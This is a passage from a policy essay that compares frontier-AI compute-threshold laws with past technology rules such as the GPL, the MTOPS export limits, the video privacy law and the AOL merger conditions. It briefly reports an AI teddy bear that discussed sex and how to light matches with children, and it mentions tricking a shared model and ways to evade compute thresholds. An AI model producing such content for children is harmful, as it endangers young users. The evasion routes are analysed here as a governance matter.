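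There is no good evidence that the frontier laws would have prevented the incidents involving cars or toys, even if they had applied. Testing whether a model will help with weapons or hacking wouldn't reveal that a car misreads a closed lane. The same is true of the most serious open case, in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica in January. NHTSA and the National Transportation Safety Board are investigating that collision as a road safety matter.

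When a toy relies on a hosted AI model, the company hosting the model can refuse to serve the toymaker. In November 2025 the consumer group PIRG reported that Kumma, a teddy bear running on an OpenAI model, had discussed sex and explained how to light matches when tested. OpenAI then suspended the toymaker's access under its own usage policies, though no frontier AI law required it to. Requiring hosts to check children's products that use their models might have stopped the bear earlier, but it would not affect toys that run a model offline.

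Defenders of model-level rules can fairly argue that lawmakers wrote them to prevent catastrophes, and that nobody should judge them by how they handle products like AI teddy bears. The case for using these rules to cover embedded AI will also get stronger if manufacturers put the same general-purpose models into many machines. Goemans and colleagues describe robots that use such models to turn instructions into movement, whereas older robots followed fixed programs. If one model runs a hospital robot, a warehouse truck and a kitchen appliance, a single way of tricking it could make all three dangerous. Three regulators might then investigate three accidents without noticing the common cause, while the model's developer could find the flaw and fix it in the model itself.

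## Past campaigns overtaken by a new way of delivering the product

The AI rules described so far are too new for anyone to know which of them will look misplaced in 2040. Older efforts to govern software, recorded music and computers are better evidence, because people have had decades to see how they turned out. In each of the four cases below, someone built a rule around one way of delivering a product, and customers moved to another. All four rules failed to some degree, so they can't show how often such rules fail, but they show how the failures happen and how long people take to respond.

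### Free software and the server

The free software movement holds that people should be able to study, change and share the programs they use. Its main legal tool is the GNU General Public License (GPL), which the nonprofit Free Software Foundation (FSF) published in 1989 and revised in 1991. Anyone may change a GPL program and keep the changes private, but whoever distributes a changed version must also offer its source code, the text that programmers edit, on the same terms.

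The GPL's requirement to share source code therefore applies when a program is distributed, which suits programs that people download or get on a disk. A company that runs a modified program on its own server isn't distributing it, so it doesn't have to give the source to the people who use the program through a website, even if there are millions of them. According to *The Affero GPLv3* (2013), a talk summary from the Southern California Linux Expo, this wasn't really a loophole, because the issue hardly arose when the FSF drafted the GPL's second version in 1991.

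The publisher Tim O'Reilly noticed the change early. His *Hardware, Software, and Infoware* (1999) described websites such as Amazon as a new kind of application. Webster's *Open Source Convention* (2000) reports a speech in which O'Reilly said that nobody had downloaded the most important software of the previous five years to a desktop. By 2003 he had applied this point to licences, telling an interviewer in Computerworld's *Tim O'Reilly* that once a company isn't distributing an application, "none of the licenses mean squat".

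By then there was a possible fix. Affero, a company that ran an online service for communities, wanted everyone who used its software over the internet to be able to get the source code. In March 2002 it published a modified GPL with a new section on network use (Affero (2002)). Under that section, if a program lets its users download its source code, anyone who modifies the program must keep that feature. The Free Software Foundation (2002) endorsed the licence and said it was considering the same clause for version 3 of the GPL.

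The decision took five years. In 2006 the Free Software Foundation (FSF) proposed a compromise that would have let programmers attach such a clause to their own code. According to the FSF's *GPLv3 Third Discussion Draft Rationale* (2007), many commercial users and their vendor allies opposed even an optional clause, partly because they feared many variants with unpredictable costs. Some developers wanted the clause to be compulsory and also disliked its wording. There were technical problems too. In *GPLv3 and Software as a Service*, Smith (2007) asked what would happen if someone changed a program to use a network protocol that can't deliver files. In March 2007 the FSF dropped the clause and promised a separate licence, the *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (2007), which it released that November.

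The FSF was slow, but it also had doubts about the goal. In his conference report *OSCON* (2006), the programmer Tim Bray wrote that O'Reilly had relayed a remark by the FSF's founder, Richard Stallman, that his ideas about freedom didn't apply to online services. Eben Moglen, the FSF's longtime lawyer, argued in 2007 that Google had every right to run programs for other people and keep its changes private. In *More on the Eben Moglen / Tim O'Reilly argument* (2007), Moen replied that a competitor could then build a closed service on someone else's work, which the GPL was invented to prevent. The central question is whether running a changed program for the public counts as private use, in which case the GPL had no gap to close.

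In the same draft, the FSF dealt much more firmly with another new form of delivery. Some manufacturers were selling devices that contained GPL programs but would not run changed versions of them. The FSF required makers of consumer devices to supply whatever a buyer needs to install a changed version. A locked device interferes with the buyer's own copy, which the FSF had always protected, while a website visitor has no copy.

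The Affero licence also had a gap. It required cloud companies to publish any changes they made to a program they offered to the public, so a company that ran the program unchanged had no changes to publish. The database company MongoDB used this licence until October 2018, when it complained that cloud vendors were capturing the value of open-source projects and contributing little. It switched to a new licence that requires anyone who sells the database as a service to also publish the software that runs the service (MongoDB, 2018).

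Wise (2018), in *MongoDB Server Side Public License, Version 1 (SSPL v1)*, thought the licence's real aim was to give MongoDB's own cloud product an unfair advantage over Amazon. Members of a mailing list at the Open Source Initiative, which certifies licences, doubted that anyone could comply with it. Horowitz (2018), in *Approval*, submitted a revised version for MongoDB and later conceded in the same thread that no wording could settle what counts as software as a service in every case. MongoDB withdrew the request in 2019, and in January 2021 the Initiative declared that the licence was not open source (Wikipedia's *Server Side Public License*). Amazon had meanwhile launched a database that imitates MongoDB's interface, so it released no code under the licence's stricter trigger.

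In *GPL, The 2-clause BSD of Network Services*, Kühn (2008) warned against expecting too much of any licence. Kühn had helped invent the Affero clause, but thought most people obey the GPL because their community expects it, and website operators kept their code closed mainly because nobody expected them to open it. The GPL still serves its original purpose wherever people distribute programs, for example on phones and routers.

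### A music law written for tape decks

Each time someone copied a copy of a cassette, the music sounded worse. Digital tape removed that limit in the 1980s, and record companies feared endless perfect copies. Congress responded with the Audio Home Recording Act of 1992, which required every digital audio recorder to contain a system that allowed copies of an original but blocked copies of those copies. Manufacturers also had to pay a royalty on each recorder, and in return consumers could copy music for private use without risking a lawsuit.

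The Act covers only devices whose recording function is mainly for copying "digital musical recordings", which must be physical objects that contain sounds and little else. According to a Senate report, Congress had in mind compact discs, digital tapes, cassettes, long-playing records, digital compact cassettes and MiniDiscs. A computer's hard drive isn't a digital musical recording because it also holds programs, and a computer isn't a covered device because copying music isn't its main purpose.

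In 1998 Diamond Multimedia released the Rio, a player about the size of a cassette, which held an hour of music. Users copied music to it from a computer as MP3 files, which are about a twelfth the size of the originals. The record companies' association sued. The trial court held that the Act covered the Rio, because otherwise anyone could escape the law by passing music through a computer, but it refused to stop sales. According to Internet Library, the court reasoned that the royalty could make up for any harm.

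The appeal court disagreed in June 1999. Judge O'Scannlain (1999), in *Recording Industry Association of America v. Diamond Multimedia Systems Inc*, accepted that excluding computers might gut the Act, but found that Congress seemed to have "expressly designed" it that way. The Senate report shows that lawmakers knew computers could record music when they left them out. But in 1992, when a single compact disc would have filled hundreds of floppy disks, they had not foreseen how compression and the internet would make computers the main way to copy music.

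A broader definition would have made the Act's royalty work, but not its copy-blocking system. The royalty depends only on someone selling a device. The copy-blocking system reads codes on a recording, and MP3 files generally have no such codes. O'Scannlain noted that a Rio with the system would have had to mark each file as an original, which other devices could then copy without limit. The Rio couldn't pass its files on, so it allowed less copying without the system than the system would have permitted. Similarly, if lawmakers extend an AI rule from hosted models to downloads, a reporting duty still works but a duty to close accounts doesn't.

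Congress never extended the Act to computers. Record companies later sued file-sharing services and then individual users. From 2003, many people paid for downloads from Apple's online store.

### A speed limit for exported computers

The US government restricts exports of powerful computers because they can help other countries design weapons. In the 1980s this was fairly simple, since there were few supercomputers and American companies made nearly all of them. Officials rated each machine in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), and a sale above the limit required a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, a report for Congress, record how often the limit had to move:

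| Announced | Limit in MTOPS | Multiple of the row above |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 195 | |
| 1994 | 1,500 | 7.7 |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 4.7 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 4.0 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 3.0 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 2.2 |

The limit in the table grew 974-fold in ten years, doubling about once a year. The table leaves out some intermediate steps, and from 1996 the figures are for civilian buyers in countries such as Russia, China and India. The 2002 limit matched the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's latest processors, so by then officials were more or less setting the limit according to what companies were selling. In 2004 an ordinary new desktop computer had a rating of 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, up to 60 times what had counted as a supercomputer in 1992.

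Buyers could also avoid the limit by linking small computers into a cluster, which raising the limit did not prevent. GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by Congress's auditors, found that people had built clusters rated at about 70,000 MTOPS from parts that needed no licence, when the limit for a single machine was 28,000. The auditors called the system ineffective, and the experts they consulted considered MTOPS outdated and invalid. Clusters were an imperfect substitute, though, and officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, said they were much easier to build than to operate.

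The government already knew this. A study commissioned by the Departments of Commerce and Defense had reached much the same conclusion about MTOPS in November 1995. Two years later Congress made the controls stricter, after reports that American computers had turned up in Russian and Chinese weapons institutes. In January 2001 President Clinton said he supported ending the controls but that the law required him to keep them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives rejected a repeal by 217 votes to 207.

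In April 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) fixed the problem by replacing MTOPS with a formula that counts only high-precision calculations. The formula multiplies the count by 0.9 for vector computers, the specialised machines that matter most for weapons work, and by 0.3 for others. With the limit at 0.75 trillion weighted operations per second, an ordinary system could reach 2.5 trillion before it needed a licence, but a vector computer only 0.83 trillion. The government set the limit at this level partly because of the clusters China had already built. It stopped trying to restrict machines it could no longer control and concentrated on those that few companies could make.

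The old controls were still of some use in the meantime. For instance, an American computer found at a Chinese military institute in 1997 was back in the United States within the year. Someone had evaded the rule, and a better formula wouldn't have prevented that.

### The same arithmetic for training compute

Laws on frontier AI also count operations, but they count the total used to train a model instead of a machine's speed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that frontier training compute doubles about every six months, twice as fast as the MTOPS limit rose. At that rate, the largest training run grows about a thousandfold in five years, and a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power passes any fixed threshold about 20 months after the leader. California's threshold of 10^26 operations may pick out a few large developers now, but it won't for long unless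 growth slows, which could well happen because someone has to pay for each doubling.

An outgrown threshold burdens AI developers in California less than it burdened computer exporters. A company that sold a computer above the MTOPS limit could lose the sale, whereas a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations mostly has to write reports. The comparison with export controls fits proposed international agreements better, because several of them would prohibit large training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. Their bans start at 10^24, 10^25 or, in two cases, 10^27 operations. The strictest also requires licensing or monitoring from 10^22 operations, so it would cover Heron Mini, the imaginary phone model from the previous section, whose training used 48 times that many.

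International limits are slow to change, too. President Bush announced the limit of 190,000 MTOPS in January 2002. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) shows that the United States did not add the matching change to the international control list to its regulations until December 2003, although exporters could use an exception in the meantime. At the present pace, frontier training compute would grow about 14-fold in 23 months.

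*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* mentions distillation, fine-tuning and splitting training across several reporting boundaries as ways to get round an AI threshold. Running a small model for longer is another. Raising the threshold would not catch any of these, just as raising the MTOPS limit never caught clusters.

But regulators have learned something since 2006. The Bureau of Industry and Security had considered counting the speed of the connections between processors, and found such alternatives too hard to define or too dependent on companies' secrets. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 and since revoked, did count it, requiring reports on clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) also gives the compute threshold a more modest role, as an initial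 filter, which MTOPS did not have for most of the time it was in use. The paper discusses tests of ability and estimates of risk as alternatives.

### Windows without a media player

In March 2004 the European Commission found that Microsoft had abused its dominance by bundling its media player with Windows. The Commission reasoned that because every new PC came with that player, film and music companies would prepare their files for it, and rival players would lose out even if they were better. It fined Microsoft €497 million and ordered it to offer a version of Windows without the player, though Microsoft could go on selling the ordinary version.

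The stripped version, Windows XP N, went on sale in 2005 at the same price. By Microsoft's count in April 2006, PC makers and resellers had bought 1,787 copies, compared with about 35.5 million copies of ordinary Windows XP in Europe.

In its order, the Commission assumed that people would play music and video in a separate program on a PC, and that whichever program came with the PC would win. Apple released iTunes for Windows in October 2003, five months before the decision, and Windows users installed it because it went with the iPod and a music store. YouTube opened in 2005, and its visitors watched videos inside a web page without choosing a media player. By September 2007, when an EU court upheld the decision, the contest between media players that had started the case had lost most of its importance.

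But sales were as low as 1,787 copies because PC makers had no reason to pay the same price for less software, which would have been true even without new technology such as the iPod. The Commission seems to have recognised this problem. In its next bundling case, over Microsoft's web browser, it accepted a screen in December 2009 that asked users to pick a browser. This gave the choice to users instead of PC makers, but Microsoft later left the screen out of an update. About 15 million people didn't see it between May 2011 and July 2012, and the Commission fined the company €561 million.

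The delay from the first clear sign of trouble to a repair differed a good deal between the four cases:

| Effort | Delivery it assumed | What people moved to | Early sign | Repair | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPL | Copies on users' machines | Programs on servers | Affero's licence, March 2002 | Separate, optional licence, November 2007 | 5 years 8 months |
| Audio Home Recording Act | Discs and tapes | Files on computers | Senate report, 1992 | None | Still open |
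| MTOPS limits | Single fast machines | Clusters and ordinary fast chips | Commissioned study, November 1995 | New formula, April 2006 | 10 years 5 months |
| Media player order | A separate program on a PC | Players tied to a device or web page | iTunes for Windows, October 2003 | Choice screen, December 2009, for browsers only | 6 years 2 months |

### How much slow procedure explains

Ignorance explains little of this, because in each case except perhaps Microsoft's, the people in charge knew about the alternative early and had often described it themselves. A more obvious explanation is that rules take a long time to make. The Commission began looking into Microsoft's media player in 2000, more than seven years before the court's judgment, and the market changed twice in that time.

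Export controls on computers show the limits of this explanation. The government revised them five times between 1993 and 2000, but each time it changed the threshold and kept the same measure. Congress did add some delay with the 1997 law, which required a six-month wait after the president justified each new notification level. Computers whose speed doubles every year get about 41% faster in six months. But Congress shortened the wait to 60 days in 2000, and the rule remained as easy to avoid as before.

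Slow procedure doesn't explain the music law either, because the gap was in the text from the start. The FSF lost only about five months out of five years when it postponed its third draft, planned for autumn 2006, to deal with a patent agreement between Microsoft and Novell.

In AI, the EU's high-risk rules fit this explanation best, because 80 months separate their first draft from their first application. AI advocates have moved faster. METR warned about unreleased models in January 2025, and by September California had a law that partly covered them. The law's weak definition of an incident explains what it missed in July 2026 better than any delay does.

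### Staff, experts and allies

People who spend years on a problem acquire skills, colleagues and procedures that suit it. Kühn described this effect among free software advocates as slipping on the "comfortable shoes" of believing that licences mattered most. By 2007 the FSF also had allies in an industry that the GPL had helped to build. Part of that industry ran modified programs on servers and stood to lose from the network clause, and the industry's objections helped to defeat it. This is the clearest of the four cases in which a coalition formed around an old trigger held back a new one.

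The computer controls created wasted work. An official testified in January 2002 that about 700 inspections of exported computers were overdue, including some for machines that were no longer advanced enough to need a licence. When the Bureau of Industry and Security rewrote its rules in 2006, it found a 500 MTOPS limit that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" when raising the others. The bureau kept another control that started at 6 MTOPS, roughly the speed of a 1980s Intel 386 chip, and converted the figure to the new units.

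RealNetworks, Microsoft's main rival in media players, settled with Microsoft for $761 million in October 2005 and dropped out of the case. The European Commission defended its media player order for two more years, so support from allies doesn't explain why it persisted. By then it needed the court to uphold its power to act against bundling, whatever happened to media players.

There is less evidence on whether AI advocacy suffers from the same problem. There seems to be no public breakdown of how much money or staff time advocacy groups and their funders devote to open weights, compute thresholds, agents or internal use. The staff numbers of the EU's AI Office and METR show only that there are few specialists. These specialists would be expensive to replace, and their skills are mostly in testing models. But METR also investigated agents at OpenAI in the summer of 2026, so those skills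 don't necessarily limit them to working on rules about release.

Opponents can also prolong the debate over an old issue. The open letter of July 2026 opposed restrictions on open-weight models when hardly anyone in Congress was proposing a ban. Anyone who wants a narrower rule on dangerous weights still has to argue with the signatories, which takes time that could go to work on agents.

Some people also keep an old target because they think it's still the right one. Moglen understood servers well and defended Google on principle. Someone who still worries about published weights in 2026 may know that most AI use goes through a host but reasonably think that private copies are more dangerous.

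### The appeal of something measurable

MTOPS survived for so long partly because it was a number, so an exporter could look up a computer's rating and know whether the sale needed a licence. People had been suggesting alternatives since 1999, but MTOPS was the easiest measure for officials to apply, and they kept it for years after they knew it no longer separated dangerous machines from ordinary ones.

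The other cases also involved rules that targeted something easy to identify. A copyright licence like the GPL has its strongest legal basis when someone copies or distributes a program, while MongoDB admitted that "software as a service" has no clear boundary. The Commission could easily check whether a copy of Windows contained a media player, but it was much harder to establish whether rival players had a fair chance.

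This preference is reasonable, because a developer can usually estimate before training whether a model will exceed 10^26 operations, but would have much more trouble deciding whether its software counts as an agent under Singapore's framework. Most drafters have chosen the measurable option. The EU, three American states and China's draft export rules all use training compute in some form, as do all four proposed international agreements that specify limits. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes concern about making such thresholds the only basis for policy, and says better measurements of what models can do may become possible.

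Training compute is also harder to measure than MTOPS was. Anyone with a computer's specifications could calculate its MTOPS rating, even if the formula was tedious. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of the existing schemes has an independent technical way to check that a developer has reported its training compute accurately or disclosed every relevant training run. For now, regulators have to rely on the companies' own figures.

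## Past rules that outlasted their technology, and rules for products that never came

The free software licence, the tape-recorder law, the computer export limits and the media player order were chosen because new technology overtook them, so treating them as typical would be selection bias. Suppose lawmakers passed 1,000 rules about technology in some period. A historian looking for failures could easily find four whether new products had overtaken 20 of the rules or 600, and would write much the same account either way.

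Looking only at failures can also mislead people about why rules fail. A rule can survive after people stop buying the product its text describes, and one surviving rule uses the words "video tape" throughout. Someone who read only about the four failures might conclude that such rules always fail, and could check this only by looking at rules that survived.

### A video rental law in the age of streaming

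In September 1987 a Washington newspaper published a profile of Robert Bork, a Supreme Court nominee, based on a list of 146 films his family had rented. *Blockbuster-era law governing privacy of video rentals gets a fresh look* (Kunzelman, 2026) reports that a video store clerk supplied the list. Congress responded in 1988 with the Video Privacy Protection Act. The Act forbids a "video tape service provider" from knowingly disclosing which videos a customer asked for or obtained, unless the customer consents or one of a few exceptions applies. Customers can sue for at least $2,500.

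The current text, the U.S. Code's *Wrongful disclosure of video tape rental or sale records*, defines such a provider as a business that rents, sells or delivers "prerecorded video cassette tapes or similar audio visual materials". The Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, *The Video Privacy Protection Act of 1988* (1988), gives examples of similar materials: laser disks, open-reel movies and CDI, an early interactive disc. Hardly anyone uses those formats now, but the word "similar" meant the Act wasn't limited to them.

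When viewers sued the streaming company Hulu for sharing their viewing choices with advertising and social networks, Hulu argued that "materials" in the Video Privacy Protection Act meant physical objects. It added that a streaming company depends on outside firms for advertising and audience measurement in a way that a video shop does not. Beeler (2012), in *In re Hulu Privacy Litigation*, rejected this because the Act "is about the video content, not about how that content was delivered". IAPP's *Judge rules VPPA applies to video streaming* (2012) reports that no court had ruled on the point before. Hulu still won the case in 2015, because the viewers couldn't show it had known that Facebook would connect their names with the videos.

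The tape-recorder law defined a recording narrowly and never covered computers. An open phrase helped the video law, but that law also regulated records of who watched what, which outlasted the tape. A streaming company keeps such records just as a rental shop did, usually in more detail.

The Senate committee left much less room for exceptions. It had seen a broad reading of "routine use" undercut the Privacy Act of 1974, so it allowed disclosures in the "ordinary course of business" only for debt collection, order fulfilment, request processing and the transfer of ownership. A company can't share viewing records for a new purpose just by calling it ordinary business.

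One part of the Act did become outdated. Customers originally had to consent in writing at the time someone sought the disclosure. That suited a single request to a shop, but not a subscriber who wanted to share everything they watched with friends. Congress changed the rule with an amendment that became law in January 2013, which EPIC's *SCOTUS to Hear Case Over Proper Scope of the Video Privacy Protection* (2026) calls the "Netflix Amendment". It allowed people to consent online and up to two years in advance.

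### What the Supreme Court has to decide

The current dispute is about who counts as a customer. Michael Salazar subscribed to an online newsletter from 247Sports, a sports site owned by Paramount, and says that Paramount told Facebook which videos he watched on the site. The Act covers any "subscriber of goods or services" from a video provider. Salazar says subscribing to the newsletter is enough, while Paramount says he must have subscribed to something audiovisual. Two federal appeals courts have sided with Salazar's reading and two with Paramount's, according to Faegre Drinker (2026), a law firm.

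The committee's report gives the example of a department store that sells video tapes, which has to protect its records of those sales but not of its other sales. The example seems to help Paramount, but it concerns which records the Act protects, and Salazar is complaining about records of videos.

The Supreme Court took the case on 26 January 2026 and heard it on 14 October, according to its docket, *Michael Salazar, Petitioner v. Paramount Global, dba 247Sports* (2025). It had not ruled by early December. Ford (2026), in *The Supreme Court Is Leaning Toward a Digital Privacy Victory*, thought Salazar would probably win, while Law360's *Justices Appear Wary Of Broad Reach For Video Privacy Law* described several justices as hesitant and worried about a flood of lawsuits. Both could be right, since the Court could accept Salazar as a customer and limit such lawsuits in some other way. If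 Paramount wins, the Act should still protect people who subscribe to a streaming service.

Critics call the Act a relic that plaintiffs' lawyers exploit. Retail Litigation Center's *Salazar v. Paramount Global* (2026) criticizes abusive class actions over routine videos that help customers shop. Much of the anger comes from the size of the damages. In 1988, a clerk who revealed one customer's rentals exposed the shop to a $2,500 claim. A website that sends the viewing records of a million subscribers to Facebook could face $2.5 billion in claims, which might persuade it to settle even a weak case. Justice Elena Kagan told Paramount's lawyer that companies could get consent or "stop selling people's private information".

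The Act's coverage is also rather arbitrary. It can protect what someone watches on a sports site but not what they read there. The committee had wanted to protect library records too, but gave up because it couldn't settle how the rule would apply to the police. The word "prerecorded" may also exclude requests for AI-generated videos, since the video doesn't exist when someone asks for it, even though a record of the request may be more revealing than a list of rented films.

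### A credit bureau law and automated hiring

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 is older than the video law and affects far more people. Credit bureaus at the time kept files on people's debts and reputations and sold reports to lenders, insurers and employers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's summary, the Act allowed bureaus to disclose records only to authorised customers, and required them to let people see their own records and provide a way to correct them.

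The Act's main definitions don't depend on how a bureau stores or sends its information. A report can be any written, oral or "other communication" about a person's credit, character, reputation or way of life, if someone uses it, or expects to, for a decision about credit, insurance, a job or a similar matter. A company is a reporting agency if, for a fee, it regularly assembles or evaluates such information to supply to others.

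This let the Federal Trade Commission apply the Act to Spokeo, a website that assembled profiles of people from social networks and other sources. The Commission said Spokeo had marketed these profiles to recruiters without following the Act, and the company paid $800,000 in 2012 to settle. Spokeo had told its users it was not a reporting agency, but the Commission did not accept this disclaimer as a defence.

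Automated screening is a harder case. If a recruitment firm uses Heron, the imaginary model, to search the web for information about job applicants and sells employers a score for each one, the firm looks much like a credit bureau, and the amount of computing that went into Heron makes no difference. This law, too, has a gap for internal use. The Act probably doesn't apply if an employer runs Heron itself on the CVs that applicants sent in, because nobody is supplying a report to anyone else.

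The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which shares responsibility for the Act, issued guidance in October 2024 that the Act could cover algorithmic scores of workers, but withdrew it in May 2025. In January 2026, job applicants sued Eightfold, which makes software that rates candidates, arguing that its ratings are reports under the Act. The Act's broad definition made it possible to apply the law to a product that did not exist in 1970, but it also left companies unsure whether they had to comply.

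The Act has lasted partly because Congress rewrote large parts of it in 1996 and 2003. Its long life doesn't mean that it works well. In a 2013 Federal Trade Commission study, about a quarter of participants found a possible error in a credit report that might affect their score, and 5% had errors serious enough that they might pay more for a loan. Businesses, on the other hand, complain that the Act is too strict. People can claim $100 to $1,000 each for wilful violations, and lawyers have brought class actions over the layout of the form on which applicants agree to a background check.

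### AOL's video messages

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) tried to regulate a product before it existed when it approved the merger of America Online (AOL) and Time Warner in January 2001. AOL ran the most popular instant messaging services, and people on rival services generally couldn't exchange messages with its users. Time Warner owned cable networks and a large library of films and music. The FCC expected messaging to become "a significant platform" for other applications (*Memorandum Opinion and Order*, 2001), and feared that the merged company would dominate the next generation of messaging, with live video over fast connections.

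The FCC therefore barred the company from offering new video messaging features over its own broadband lines until it opened its messaging system to rivals. It could do this by adopting a common technical standard, or by signing a contract with one competitor and then two more within 180 days. It could also have the ban lifted by showing that circumstances had changed. Gerald Faulhaber, an economist who had advised the agency on the merger, notes in *Network effects and merger analysis* that the condition covered future generations of AOL's messaging but not the present one. It did not help customers who wanted to send a text message to a friend on a rival service.

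AOL chose to show that circumstances had changed. According to the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2003), AOL's share of messaging had fallen from 61.5% in December 2000 to 58.5% in February 2003, and Microsoft and Yahoo already offered video chat. The FCC lifted the condition in the summer of 2003. The vote was 3–2, with both Democrats against, according to the Associated Press' *FCC to allow AOL to add video features to instant-messaging software* (2003). *Statement of Commissioners Michael J. Copps and Jonathan S. Adelstein, Dissenting* pointed out that AOL still had more users than all its competitors combined.

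The condition did harm mainly by reducing competition. In *Statement of Chairman Michael K. Powell*, Powell complained that the government had kept one company out of a fast-changing market for two and a half years, and that the harm the government feared had never appeared. The condition also discouraged the cooperation it was supposed to produce, because Microsoft and Yahoo could keep AOL out of their new market by refusing to connect with it. Powell somewhat overstated the condition's effect, since the ban applied only to AOL Time Warner's own broadband lines and most AOL customers still used telephone modems. Nobody seems to have estimated how much customers lost.

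The FCC was right that messaging would become a platform, as WhatsApp and China's WeChat later showed, but it picked the wrong company, AOL, which closed its messenger in 2017. In 2024 the EU began requiring Meta to open WhatsApp and Messenger to rival services, starting with text messages between two people and leaving calls for later. The remedy was similar to the FCC's, but the EU applied it to products people already used.

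The FCC did at least limit the damage from a wrong forecast. It let AOL ask for relief, and the condition would have expired in January 2006 anyway.

### Electronic persons

On 16 February 2017 the European Parliament adopted *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, a resolution that asked the European Commission to propose legislation. Among many other things, it suggested considering "a specific legal status for robots in the long run" (quoted in Out-Law's *Robots might have 'electronic persons' status under future EU laws*). Under that status, the most advanced autonomous robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they caused.

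A company is already a legal person in this sense, and pays its debts from its own assets. A robot has no assets unless someone provides them, so robot personhood would need a fund or insurance. If the purchasing agent that spent €18,000 on flour were a legal person with a €5,000 fund, the bakery could recover €5,000 from it and would need a claim against the agent's builder for the other €13,000. If personhood protected the builder from that claim, the bakery would be worse off than under ordinary liability. The Parliament also suggested compulsory insurance and a compensation fund, either of which could pay victims without making the robot a person.

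More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics signed an open letter against the idea in April 2018. A Commission expert group rejected it in 2019, and in October 2020 the Parliament itself said AI systems didn't need legal personality. The EU instead revised its law on defective products to cover software, including AI, and the new rules apply to products sold from 9 December 2026. They make the manufacturer liable but, like the old rules, wouldn't cover the bakery's loss.

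The electronic personhood proposal imposed no direct costs on companies because the resolution was never binding. But officials and academics spent time on a debate that lasted more than three years and drew attention away from the resolution's more practical suggestions. There is no public estimate of how much time and attention this took. The debate may have had some value, since it made the EU consider who should pay when a machine acts unpredictably.

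It is a little early to call this forecast wrong, though robots independent enough to make their owner or maker the wrong person to sue have not yet arrived. The resolution covered legal questions foreseeable in the next 10 to 15 years, a period that ends in February 2027 at the earliest. Software agents now act with much less supervision than the robots of 2017, and who pays for their mistakes is still unsettled.

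### Present and future targets

In the table, a rule counts as useful if it still achieved much of its purpose after the product changed. A rule about a future product counts as useful if it helped once that product arrived.

| | Useful | Not very useful |
|---|---|---|
| Aimed at the present form | Video Privacy Protection Act; Fair Credit Reporting Act; GPL | Tape-recorder law; computer export limits; media player order |
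| Aimed at a future form | Affero's network clause, in part | AOL messaging condition; electronic personhood |

Some of these placements are debatable. The export limits did some good for a time. Affero's clause was about software run on servers, which was still in the future for most programmers in 2002 but was already Affero's business.

The AOL condition and electronic personhood are included as examples of forecasts that went wrong, just as the two privacy laws are included as examples of rules that lasted, so the bottom row can't show that aiming at the future is a bad idea. Someone who looked for successful forecasts could probably fill the row's other cell.

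When a product never comes into use, it can also be hard to tell whether the rule against it worked. In 1995 governments agreed to ban laser weapons designed to blind people permanently, before armies had widely adopted them. These weapons are still not a normal part of warfare. The ban may have prevented their spread, or armies may never have wanted them much.

### A list from before anyone knew the outcome

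Using a list made before the results were known can reduce selection bias, and the Senate committee's 1988 report contains one. To show that the video bill had precedents, the committee described eleven privacy laws that Congress had passed since 1970, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act and laws on school records, tax returns, bank records and cable television. All eleven are still in force in some form.

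This is better evidence than the four failures are that rules can outlast the technology of their time. But Congress seldom repeals anything, so a law can stay in force for decades after it has stopped being much use. One of the eleven, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986, has in one respect lasted less well than the law about video tapes, although the committee reported in 1988 that people generally regarded it as "the most advanced privacy legislation" Congress had passed. The 1986 law required the police to get a warrant to read an email that a provider had stored for up to 180 days, but not an older one. At the time, people usually downloaded their mail, so old messages on a provider's computer looked abandoned. Later, people began to keep years of mail online. A federal appeals court held in 2010 that the Constitution required a warrant regardless of an email's age, but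 Congress has not removed the distinction from the statute.

Even this list covers only one subject in one country, and only bills that passed. To make a proper estimate, researchers would have to take every technology law from some period, including those nobody sues over, decide in advance what counts as useful, and follow each one.

The table is much too small for that. Three of the six rules aimed at a present form were useful. If those six were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true share of useful rules would run from roughly 12% to 88%. They were not chosen at random, so the uncertainty is even greater.

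The video law shows that a rule can outlast the product it names, and the AOL condition shows that looking further ahead doesn't always make a rule more useful. These cases can also suggest what to check in a current rule, such as whether its trigger depends on a particular machine or on something the next machine will also do. But neither the tape-recorder law nor the video law makes it more or less likely that a threshold of 10^26 operations will be useful in ten years, because that depends on how developers train and use models in the meantime.

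## Foresight methods and how well they have worked

People drafting AI rules today can't know how models will be deployed in ten years, but waiting to find out also has drawbacks. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so many companies and customers depend on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Later writers called this the Collingridge dilemma.

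A government can ease the dilemma by learning about a technology's effects sooner or by making decisions that are easy to reverse. Collingridge preferred reversible decisions because he doubted that anyone could forecast well enough. There is now a fair amount of evidence on whether he was right.

### Delphi surveys

In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questionnaire at least twice. Before they answer again, they see a summary of everyone's answers and can change their own. The survey produces a middle estimate of the year each development will happen. Japan's government has run such a survey about every five years since 1971, looking roughly 30 years ahead, and has checked how earlier forecasts turned out.

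About 70% of the 4,320 topics in the first five surveys had come true at least in part by the end of 2009, according to *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?* (Yokoo, 2011). The graders didn't check whether topics had come true in the predicted year, since it was often hard to say exactly when they had.

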